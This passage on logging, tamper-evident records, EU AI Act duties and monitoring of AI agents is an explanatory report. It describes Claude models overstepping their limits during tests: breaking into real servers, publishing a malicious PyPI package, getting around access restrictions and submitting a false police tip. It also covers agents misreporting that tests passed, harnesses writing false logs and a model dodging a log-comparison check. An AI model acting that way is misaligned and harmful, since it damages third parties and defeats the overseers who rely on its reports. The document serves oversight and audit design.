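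The default matters most where no law like California's applies. In October 2026, some police departments in Michigan had already started using AI for reports and others were still deciding whether to, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

With the feature on, the system keeps the draft the officer previewed before inserting it into the editor. It does not keep edited versions, or the headers, footers and deliberate errors that the software added afterwards. Before inserting a draft, the officer can ask for a shorter or longer version or add details, but Axon does not say whether the system keeps the versions these requests replace.

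A second setting can delete a draft when the agency deletes the recordings it was based on. An agency that keeps its reports longer than its recordings would then lose the draft too early to comply with SB 524, and Axon warns such agencies to leave this setting off.

The largest gap is that Draft One does not store the notes officers type or dictate, even though it works them into the draft. The audit trail records only whether the officer provided any. If their agency allows it, officers can also generate a draft without a recording by describing the incident in their notes. The notes are then the draft's only source, and the audit trail shows only that they existed. Courts may eventually have to decide whether a dictated note is part of the "video and audio footage" that California agencies must identify.

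In other respects the audit trail is more useful than a bare list of requests. Agencies can block Draft One for certain incidents, and by default it does not work for felonies or when an officer has made an arrest. The audit trail records each request with the incident type, charge level and arrest status that the officer entered. A supervisor can therefore see if an officer who was refused a draft for a felony changed the entry to a misdemeanour and tried again. Refusals belong in a log because the successful request would look normal by itself.

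### Squirrels and word counts

Draft One's safeguards are also meant to make officers read what they sign. One optional setting plants obvious errors in the text after the officer inserts it, and the officer must remove them before copying or submitting the report. Examples in the Axon manual include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool.

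Removing the squirrels shows that an officer at least skimmed the page, but it is weak evidence that the officer would notice if the draft had confused the driver with the passenger. In the earlier study of teaching assessments, experts did worse on smaller planted errors, and none of the errors was as conspicuous as the squirrels. An officer could also learn to look only for the absurd sentence.

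Planted errors could provide much better evidence of attention. Because the software can locate them and blocks the report until they are removed, an agency could in principle use more realistic ones, such as a wrong street name, and record how many the officer corrected before first trying to submit. This would give an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch, but the audit entries Axon lists don't include such a count. Realistic errors would also carry a risk, since an officer who read the wrong street name several times might come to remember it.

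Another setting requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, or warns them if they have not. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, but removing a planted error does not. Some drafts contain bracketed gaps where the audio lacked a detail, and text typed into those gaps also counts.

For a 400-word draft, a 10% threshold requires changing 40 words. An officer could meet it by moving a 40-word paragraph to the end, or by filling in a few gaps, without checking any of the AI's statements. Another officer might watch the whole recording, find one serious mistake and change "left hand" to "right hand". The software would still require that officer to change 39 more words. These extra changes also make the stored draft less useful, because anyone comparing it with the final report has to find the important correction among the rewording.

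EFF reports that Axon told one police department about a bug that had let officers bypass these safeguards at least three times. Even when the safeguards work, they are better at preventing an officer from submitting a completely unread draft than at showing how well anyone read it.

The signature has similar limits. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection, and the log keeps the statement's full wording. But an officer working in Axon's evidence system can copy up to half of a draft, in short pieces, before the software asks for a signature. Some users may also have only a transcript to check the draft against, because when an agency creates a new type of user account, the default permissions allow the person to read transcripts but not to play the recordings. If the transcript has "I did it" where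 the speaker said "I didn't do it", it would appear to confirm the same mistake in the draft.

### Tracing a sentence back

The table applies the list of fields to a Draft One report in May 2026, assuming that the agency has switched on draft retention.

| What to record | What survives |
|---|---|
| Recordings | Their identifiers, and the recordings themselves until the agency deletes them |
| Officer's notes | Only whether the officer provided any |
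| System prompt, model version, settings and seed | Not among the audit entries that Axon lists |
| Raw output | The unedited draft |
| Tool calls | None to record, since the program only drafts text |
| Policy checks | The incident details entered for each request, and changes to the agency's settings |
| Human edits | No history, but a comparison of the draft and the final report shows the overall difference |
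| Approval | The officer's name and the wording of the statement, but not how carefully the officer read the report |

Axon may hold some of the missing technical details. In 2024 it was already tracking which reports used Draft One, although its customers could not easily do so. The stored drafts also come with metadata that the manual describes only as "relevant". A defence lawyer cannot count on Axon's tracking or this metadata to supply the missing details.

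Suppose an official report contains the sentence "The driver told me he had been drinking", and the driver denies saying it. If the sentence is missing from the stored draft, the officer probably added it, or took it from another version that the system did not keep. If the driver can be heard saying it on the recording, the matter is settled, whoever wrote the sentence. Before the change to Draft One, only the check against the recording was possible.

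A sentence that appears in the draft but not on the recording is difficult to trace. It may come from a transcription error, which the transcript would show. Some versions of Draft One also use information the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report, so a lawyer would need to look there too. If the sentence is in neither the transcript nor the rest of the report, and the log shows that the officer gave no notes, the AI almost certainly made it up. But if the officer did give notes, the sentence could have come from the officer's memory or from the AI, and nothing in the system can show which.

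Keeping the notes would resolve most such cases and add perhaps a few hundred words to each file. It might also change what officers write. Axon currently encourages them to think of the notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only", and some would be more guarded if they knew a defence lawyer could read them.

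## Keeping logs intact, and the law on how long to keep them

When an AI run cannot be repeated, its log may be the only evidence of what happened. But an ordinary log is a file or a database table, and anyone with administrator access can change or delete entries, or add backdated ones. The organisation that keeps the log is often the one its contents could embarrass. If a shop's log records that a manager approved a refund at 14:02, a customer who disputes this has to take the shop's word that nobody has edited the entry.

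Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to make a log tamper-evident. Their methods make later changes to an entry detectable but do not prevent them.

### Hashes and chains

The basic tool for detecting changes to a log is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Designers of hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash. Someone who wrote down a log's hash last month can therefore recalculate it today to see whether the log has changed.

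In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1, entry 2)
h3 = hash(h2, entry 3)
```

If someone alters entry 2, h2 and every hash after it change. The latest hash therefore depends on the whole history. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who published *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* in 1991.

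A hash chain by itself does little to restrain the log's keeper, who can alter an entry, recalculate the hashes from that point on and present a new chain that verifies. Signing the log doesn't help either, because the keeper can sign the altered version. Someone else has to hold an earlier hash, called a checkpoint. The keeper could send one to an auditor every hour, or publish it. If the keeper later changes an entry that the checkpoint covers, the recalculated hash won't match the checkpoint. The keeper can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, so a company that sends one a day can falsify up to a day of its log.

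*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, describes a way to protect logs from an intruder rather than from a dishonest log keeper. The computer replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in on Friday therefore doesn't have the keys for Thursday's entries and cannot alter them undetected.

### Proving one entry among a million

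A chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check a single entry. The keeper has to supply everything between that entry and the checkpoint, which in a log of a million entries could mean handing over hundreds of thousands of other people's conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, and so on up to a single hash, the root. With eight entries, A to H, it looks like this:

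```
                 root
             /          \
        ABCD              EFGH
       /    \            /    \
     AB      CD        EF      GH
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to confirm that C is in the log. The keeper supplies C and three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result equals the root, C was in the log when the keeper calculated the root. The auditor has not seen any other entry.

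Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that an entry is in it. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion entries, it would take 30 hashes.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed this into a practical log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their proofs for a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes, according to *Right to History* (2026). Their design also allows a short proof that a newer version of a log contains all of an older one, so an auditor with last month's root can confirm that the keeper has only added to the log since.

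The largest use of the method is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper specified in 2013. A web browser uses a certificate, which is a signed file, to check that it has reached the real site. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created a false one for Google. Certificate Transparency puts each certificate in public, append-only Merkle logs, where site owners can look for certificates they did not request. The system now covers billions of certificates.

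It works partly because certificates are public, so anyone can search the logs. An AI system's logs usually contain private text, so an outsider would see only the root. A dishonest keeper could then show one root to an auditor and another to a customer, who would have to compare roots to find out.

### Tamper-evident logs for agents

Several systems from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* describes PunkGo, which logs agents' actions at the operating-system level. *NovaFabric* seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature and a timestamp from an outside service, then adds it to a separate Merkle log for each customer. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a recorder that encrypts the content of events by default, lets the owner disclose one event at a time, and records its hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

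*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that timestamping services and public logs may provide similar protection to a blockchain, though each requires trust in different parties. It also warns that if the operator runs the tamper-evident log, everyone still has to rely on the operator. Emailing a checkpoint every hour to an auditor both sides trust could be simpler than using a blockchain and just as good.

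*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 deployed agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the software wrote that log itself. The other 13 had no such log. A language model examined the code, and a second model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

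### A sealed log can still be false

A hash chain protects an entry only once it is in the log, so it doesn't guard against entries that were false when written or events that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its aims.

Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding agent. Like other agents, aider relies on a harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to aider's harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

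Records can also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the released version, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those records still looked complete, and a hash chain would have preserved them with the gaps. Among 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

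Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and a human panel whether anyone had tampered with the records. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. The human panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

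Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this problem cannot be solved from the log alone. Suppose a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent sends three emails, two of them approved, and omits the unapproved one from its log. The log is then identical to the one it would have produced if it had sent only the two approved emails. No method that reads only this log can distinguish the honest case from the dishonest one, however many signatures and checkpoints the log has.

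### A second writer

The remedy is a second record, written by something outside the agent's control. Dai and colleagues place their ledger where the harness cannot bypass it. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every process the agent starts and every file it changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Entries missing from the harness's record are omissions, and entries that appear only there are inventions or alterations.

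The ledger exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a stricter test, the researchers set the rules for comparison before making 84 new runs with a third company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented content in the 84 genuine records. It reported omissions in 15 of those records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

Whoever runs the ledger could falsify it too, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from those runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. Few auditors could do this routinely, but it shows that a provider's records can serve as a third source of evidence.

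The ledger can miss some false records. A harness can give the model the same false information that it writes in the record, for example that a failed test passed, and the ledger's copy of the conversation then contains it too. The other half of the ledger caught this in all 11 runs where it happened, because it had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. But an exit code does not show what a program printed, so both halves can miss a change to the last output of a run, which never goes back to the model. A model that had the comparison rules also escaped detection by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change to the rules stopped this in the next round of attempts, but the new version also raised some false alarms.

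A company can have a second system log an agent's actions without special software. In an invented case, Zhao uses three logs: the agent's own, that of the server that issues permissions, and that of the mail gateway that handles every external email. The signature on the agent's log is valid, but the log lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway's lists four. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth, and the gateway would have to record which program sent it to determine which.

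One email from the agent with no approval in a complete server log is enough to disprove the company's claim. Supporting the claim takes more evidence, because an auditor needs an independent record of every email. If the server's log for that hour no longer exists, a missing approval proves nothing, because the approval may have been recorded in that log.

The same arrangement would have helped only partly with the green lamp. The payment company's records would confirm that the shop's agent refunded £45, and when, but they could not show that the stated reason, "damaged", was false. The agent did write that word, so two parties keeping honest logs would both record it.

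### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with logs. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An assistant that only drafts ordinary marketing emails is not high-risk, so these articles do not apply to it.

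| Article | Who | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime, for the ability to log |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires the system to be able to record events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of operation. It does not mention prompts, outputs or model versions. Zhao objects that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

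Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, is the only use for which the law lists what the log must contain: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These records allow someone to challenge a false match. The list does not include input that produced no match, so a log could comply and still hold nothing about a wanted person whom the system missed. That is a sensible trade-off, since logging all input would mean keeping the face of everyone who walked past.

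*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, and *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, both require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months. If rejected job applicants typically learn of a problem after eight months, keeping logs for only six would be hard to call appropriate. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set different rules. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

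### When the duties begin

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the three articles without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

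The duties do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old design. A provider that replaces the language model inside an exempt product will have to decide whether that is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

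The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products where other product law gives at least equal protection. However, the EU's AI Office can order companies it directly supervises to retain any data it needs to assess compliance. These include companies that provide AI systems built on general-purpose models they also developed.

### Two unfinished standards

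Because the articles are general, much of the practical detail will come from two standards. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains how they fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out the technical basis for logging. The European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it and connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

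Neither was final in September 2026. Countries voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, and Zhao reports that the final draft reached ISO's stage 50.20, the start of the last ballot, on 28 August. The European committee sent its draft out for comment in May 2026. Publication is listed for 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline.

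The German engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes the international draft, which lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention as triggers for logging. Entries should include times, component identifiers, user identities where privacy permits, and error details such as severity and any attempts to recover. Much of this suits conventional faults, but a model that misstates the notice period in a lease does not produce an error code. The draft sets no fixed format and, according to VDE, advises keeping logs for the long term only where law or regulation requires it.

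The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is narrower than reconstructing why an applicant received a particular answer.

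The draft can require logs to be kept for longer than six months. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft also uses a borrowed definition of integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain provides neither, since it would have verified every one of aider's false records. Buying a "tamper-proof" log therefore may not be enough to meet this part of the standard.

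### The duty to delete

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast limits how much personal data an organisation may keep and for how long. Article 5 allows it to hold only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The July amendment to the AI Act confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data handled under the Act.

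The GDPR and the AI Act conflict less than they seem to. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, and people's right to have their data erased does not extend to data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. A deployer of a high-risk recruitment system can therefore justify keeping the required logs for six months. It would need a separate justification for keeping a full transcript of every conversation, because the AI Act does not require transcripts. The AI Act's minimum does not apply to systems that are not high-risk, so their deployers need their own reason to keep anything.

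A full audit trail almost inevitably conflicts with data minimisation, because nobody knows in advance which runs someone will dispute. The deployer therefore records a great deal about every run, including the vast majority that nobody will dispute. If a second writer also logs each run, the amount collected doubles. The ledger that Dai and colleagues built needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form they used to store it.

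### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can also order a company to keep logs it planned to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The newspaper had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might delete the evidence.

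OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, after the parties reached an agreement, Wang ended the general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

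The publishers had good reason to want the old logs, because new requests to ChatGPT could show only what a current model produces, not what earlier models had produced for users. But users who had pressed "delete" reasonably expected their chats to be deleted. OpenAI said that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu customers, or business customers whose arrangements meant that it stored no content. When OpenAI stores no content, the customer cannot ask it for a copy to check an old answer.

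### What each compromise gives up

An organisation can delete content and still verify its hash chain if, from the start, each link covers a hash of the entry's content and the content itself is stored elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends a similar separation for blockchains, with sensitive content kept off them because blockchain data is hard to erase.

Three compromises build on this. An organisation can keep only the hash of the content. It can encrypt each person's content with a separate key and destroy the key when the content is due for deletion, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. Or it can delete content early and keep metadata, such as times, model names and approvals, for longer.

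Suppose a customer claims in January that a shop's AI assistant promised a full refund the previous March, and the shop has already deleted the logs under its deletion policy.

| What the shop still has | What it can check | What it can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the conversation | Whether a copy the customer produces is identical to the original | What the assistant said, if nobody has an exact copy |
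| Encrypted text with the key destroyed | That a record existed in March and has not changed since | What the assistant said, and whether the customer's copy is genuine |
| Metadata | When the conversation took place, which model answered, and whether the assistant called the refund tool | What the customer asked, and what the assistant promised |

Someone can recover a short entry from its hash by guessing. A graphics card can calculate billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so anyone who obtains the hash of a ten-digit phone number can try every possibility within seconds. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, to the entry before hashing it. But anyone who steals the salt can start guessing again, and if the shop destroys it, the hash can no longer be used to check a copy. Instead of keeping the salt, the shop can give it to the customer along with a copy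 of the conversation. The copy must be preserved exactly, since even one extra space will keep it from matching the hash.

Separate keys keep the content fully checkable until deletion, which makes them the best choice while a dispute is still likely. They do not reduce what the organisation collects in the meantime, and a court can order it to produce the keys. An organisation could also destroy a key to get rid of awkward evidence, and the chain would then show only that a record had existed.

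Long-lived metadata can help find patterns, such as a rise in refunds after a model update, but it cannot show whether a particular answer was right. A saved seed is useless without the prompt, and an approval is hard to judge without the approved text.

How long to keep content should therefore depend on how long mistakes take to surface. A shop might keep conversations for a few months beyond its returns deadline, and an employer might keep the material behind a rejection until the time for a legal challenge has passed. Each could keep the metadata longer and limit access to the people who need it. The organisation should also log each deletion, with the date and the rule that required it. Otherwise, an investigator who later finds a gap cannot tell whether the organisation followed its policy or deleted a record it wanted to hide.

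## Monitoring: reading the logs in time to act

Monitoring means reading logs or live activity in order to notice problems and act on them. Without it, an organisation can keep complete, tamper-evident records for as long as the law requires and still first hear of a problem from the person it harmed. The shop that refunded the green lamp had the customer's message from the start, but a week might pass before anyone read it.

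### From a rule to a response

A full monitoring system has five parts. The first is a set of fixed rules. Each rule applies a yes-or-no test to one log entry, or to one action that an agent is about to take, such as whether a refund exceeds £100 or whether a web address is missing from the approved list. Rules take so little computation that they can be applied to every run. They miss problems that nobody foresaw, and they don't account for meaning, so a rule that looks for web addresses will flag an agent that merely quotes one.

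Statistical alarms compare counts from many runs with the usual level. Suppose the shop normally refunds 100 items a day as damaged. If these refunds are independent of one another, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10, so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 130. If the agent starts misreading 20 wrong-colour complaints a day as damage reports, the count rises to about 120, which is too low to trigger the daily alarm. Over three days, the total is about 360, against a normal 300 and a threshold of about 352, so an alarm on the three-day total would probably go off. The shop would then know that refunds for damage are up, but not which ones are wrong. These alarms can't detect a single bad refund, or a fault that already existed when the shop measured its normal level.

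A model-based reader takes the transcript of a run and a description of what to look for, and returns a score or a flag, often with an explanation. Some read only the agent's actions, some only its written reasoning, and some both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Such a reader could notice that the reason "damaged" does not fit a message about the wrong colour. But like any model judge, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

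Next, a person reviews the alarm and the evidence behind it and decides whether to dismiss the alarm, fix something later or stop the agent now. This step fails when there are too many alarms, or when an alarm arrives without the log entries needed to judge it.

The response carries out the decision by blocking a tool call, ending the run, cancelling the agent's keys or warning the people affected. It fails if it comes too late or if nobody has the means to stop the agent. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to interrupt an agent as a separate principle from human oversight.

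When minutes matter, the system has to act before a person reviews the case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. However, a false alarm also ends a legitimate task.

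### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. A monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It therefore flags 9 bad runs and about 1,000 good ones, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real.

The table compares this monitor with some alternatives, assuming that a person needs five minutes to judge each alarm.

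| Arrangement | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 |
| One monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 |
| A second monitor rereads the alarms, with independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.5 |
| A second monitor rereads the alarms, but repeats half of the false ones | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% | 42 |

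Either kind of second monitor also misses some of the bad runs that the first one caught.

Even the first arrangement is far better than reading at random. A reviewer who opened 1,009 random runs would expect to find 0.1 bad ones instead of 9. The difficulty is getting a reviewer who has just dismissed 100 alarms to read the next one carefully.

The problem disappears when bad runs are common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Across all 43 runs, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about eight of the nine and most likely raise no false alarms. A monitor's record in a test where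 bad behaviour is common is therefore a poor guide to how many of its alarms will be real in ordinary use.

### Comparing an agent's report with its log

Agents usually finish a task by reporting what they did, and a busy person may read only that report. A monitor can compare it with the log. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" although its log records two failures. A fixed rule could catch this conflict by counting failures, but agents can phrase false reports in many ways, so catching them in general calls for a model that can read the reports.

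Gong and Chen's paper, from November 2026, describes a way to reduce the compute that reader needs. They used an existing checker, a small model with about 2 billion parameters. It receives the report and the evidence, then lists unsupported passages, quoting each one and naming the type of error. An empty list means no alarm. Gong and Chen noticed that the list always opens with the same seven formatting tokens, and that the eighth token shows whether the list will be empty. The model can stop there if the user only needs to know whether a report needs a closer look. They also supplied the seven fixed tokens in the input, so the model had to generate only one.

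On 2,015 reports by coding agents, this cut the processing time on one GPU by 84.84%, from 446 to 68 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy. Those times leave out loading the model and preparing the text. At the faster rate, 100,000 reports would take about an hour instead of six, so an operator could plausibly check every one. The model still has to process all the evidence, and total tokens fell by less than 1%, so a company that pays a provider by the token should not expect its bill to fall by 85%.

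The fast version flagged 788 of the 1,014 faulty reports, missed 226, and wrongly flagged 87 of the 1,001 sound ones. Nine in ten of its alarms were real, but only because half of the reports in the test were faulty. If one report in 100 were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, 100,000 reports would produce about 780 real alarms and 8,600 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real.

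Stopping at the eighth token also means the operator cannot tell from the alarm which passage is wrong. They can generate the full list for flagged reports only, which keeps most of the saving when alarms are uncommon.

This comparison catches an agent that misreports its work, but not one that deletes the wrong file and truthfully says so. It also assumes that the log is complete and accurate, and experiments by Dai and colleagues showed that an agent's own harness can omit events or record events that never happened.

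### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic had detailed records of what its models did in tests, and it still took months to discover some of their actions. On 9 October 2026 it published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
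- submitting a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it has informed each agency and briefed the White House.

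Anthropic found most of the cases by going back over old transcripts. The search, described in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. Anthropic then widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, looking first for incidents as serious as those it had already disclosed. It found none, and then looked for milder cases. The search was still going on in October and had yet to cover a much larger pool of transcripts and the company's own everyday use of Claude.

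The false tip was one of the milder cases. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in limiting the harm.

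The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) covers their complaint that the company had left them uninformed for months. Anthropic itself did not find out for more than two months, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If so, at least three-quarters of the delay came from Anthropic not reading the record, and less than three weeks from deciding what to do about it.

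Starting with the most dangerous tests was a sensible way to search a backlog, but catching the tip did not require a skilled reviewer. A model told to make up tasks on random pages will sooner or later put made-up information into a real form. A fixed rule against submitting forms outside an approved list of sites would have stopped the tip at the time.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and will keep it off until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models, because in most of the cases a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Rijo writes that the new tools blocked every case in the report. This test was necessary but easy, because the developers knew the cases. The report does not give the number of incidents Anthropic found or transcripts it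 examined, so outsiders cannot work out how common the behaviour was.

AISI drew similar conclusions from its own incident. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Before resuming them, it tightened restrictions on internet access and began monitoring tests while they run, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What the transcripts could and could not settle

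The more serious incidents that Anthropic had already disclosed came from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models broke into real systems in four incidents.

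According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of these incidents, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At five minutes per transcript, human review would have taken about 770,000 hours.

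The larger scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

The transcripts show what the models did. Claude Mythos 5, for example, reached the real internet at its 30th action, and around its 1,400th it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. An alarm at the first contact would have left more than 1,300 actions to stop the run before the package was published. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even a person who checked the alarms a few times a day might have been quick enough. A monitor that read only finished transcripts would have been too late.

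The transcripts were not enough to determine what the models believed. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September the company had changed its mind, and regretted making strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

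Several experiments led to the change. Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript, with small changes. When they added evidence at one point that the internet was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. With or without the added evidence, it went on to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live made it abandon its original route for publishing the package. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

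Restarts like these are a good use for a log when an exact rerun is impossible. They require the full text of every tool result up to the restart and access to the model, so a customer could not have run them on a retired model. They also show that a single transcript is weak evidence of what a model usually does. Another model in these incidents identified its target as real and stopped the attack, which looks like good judgement in the transcript, but when researchers restarted it, it usually continued the attack.

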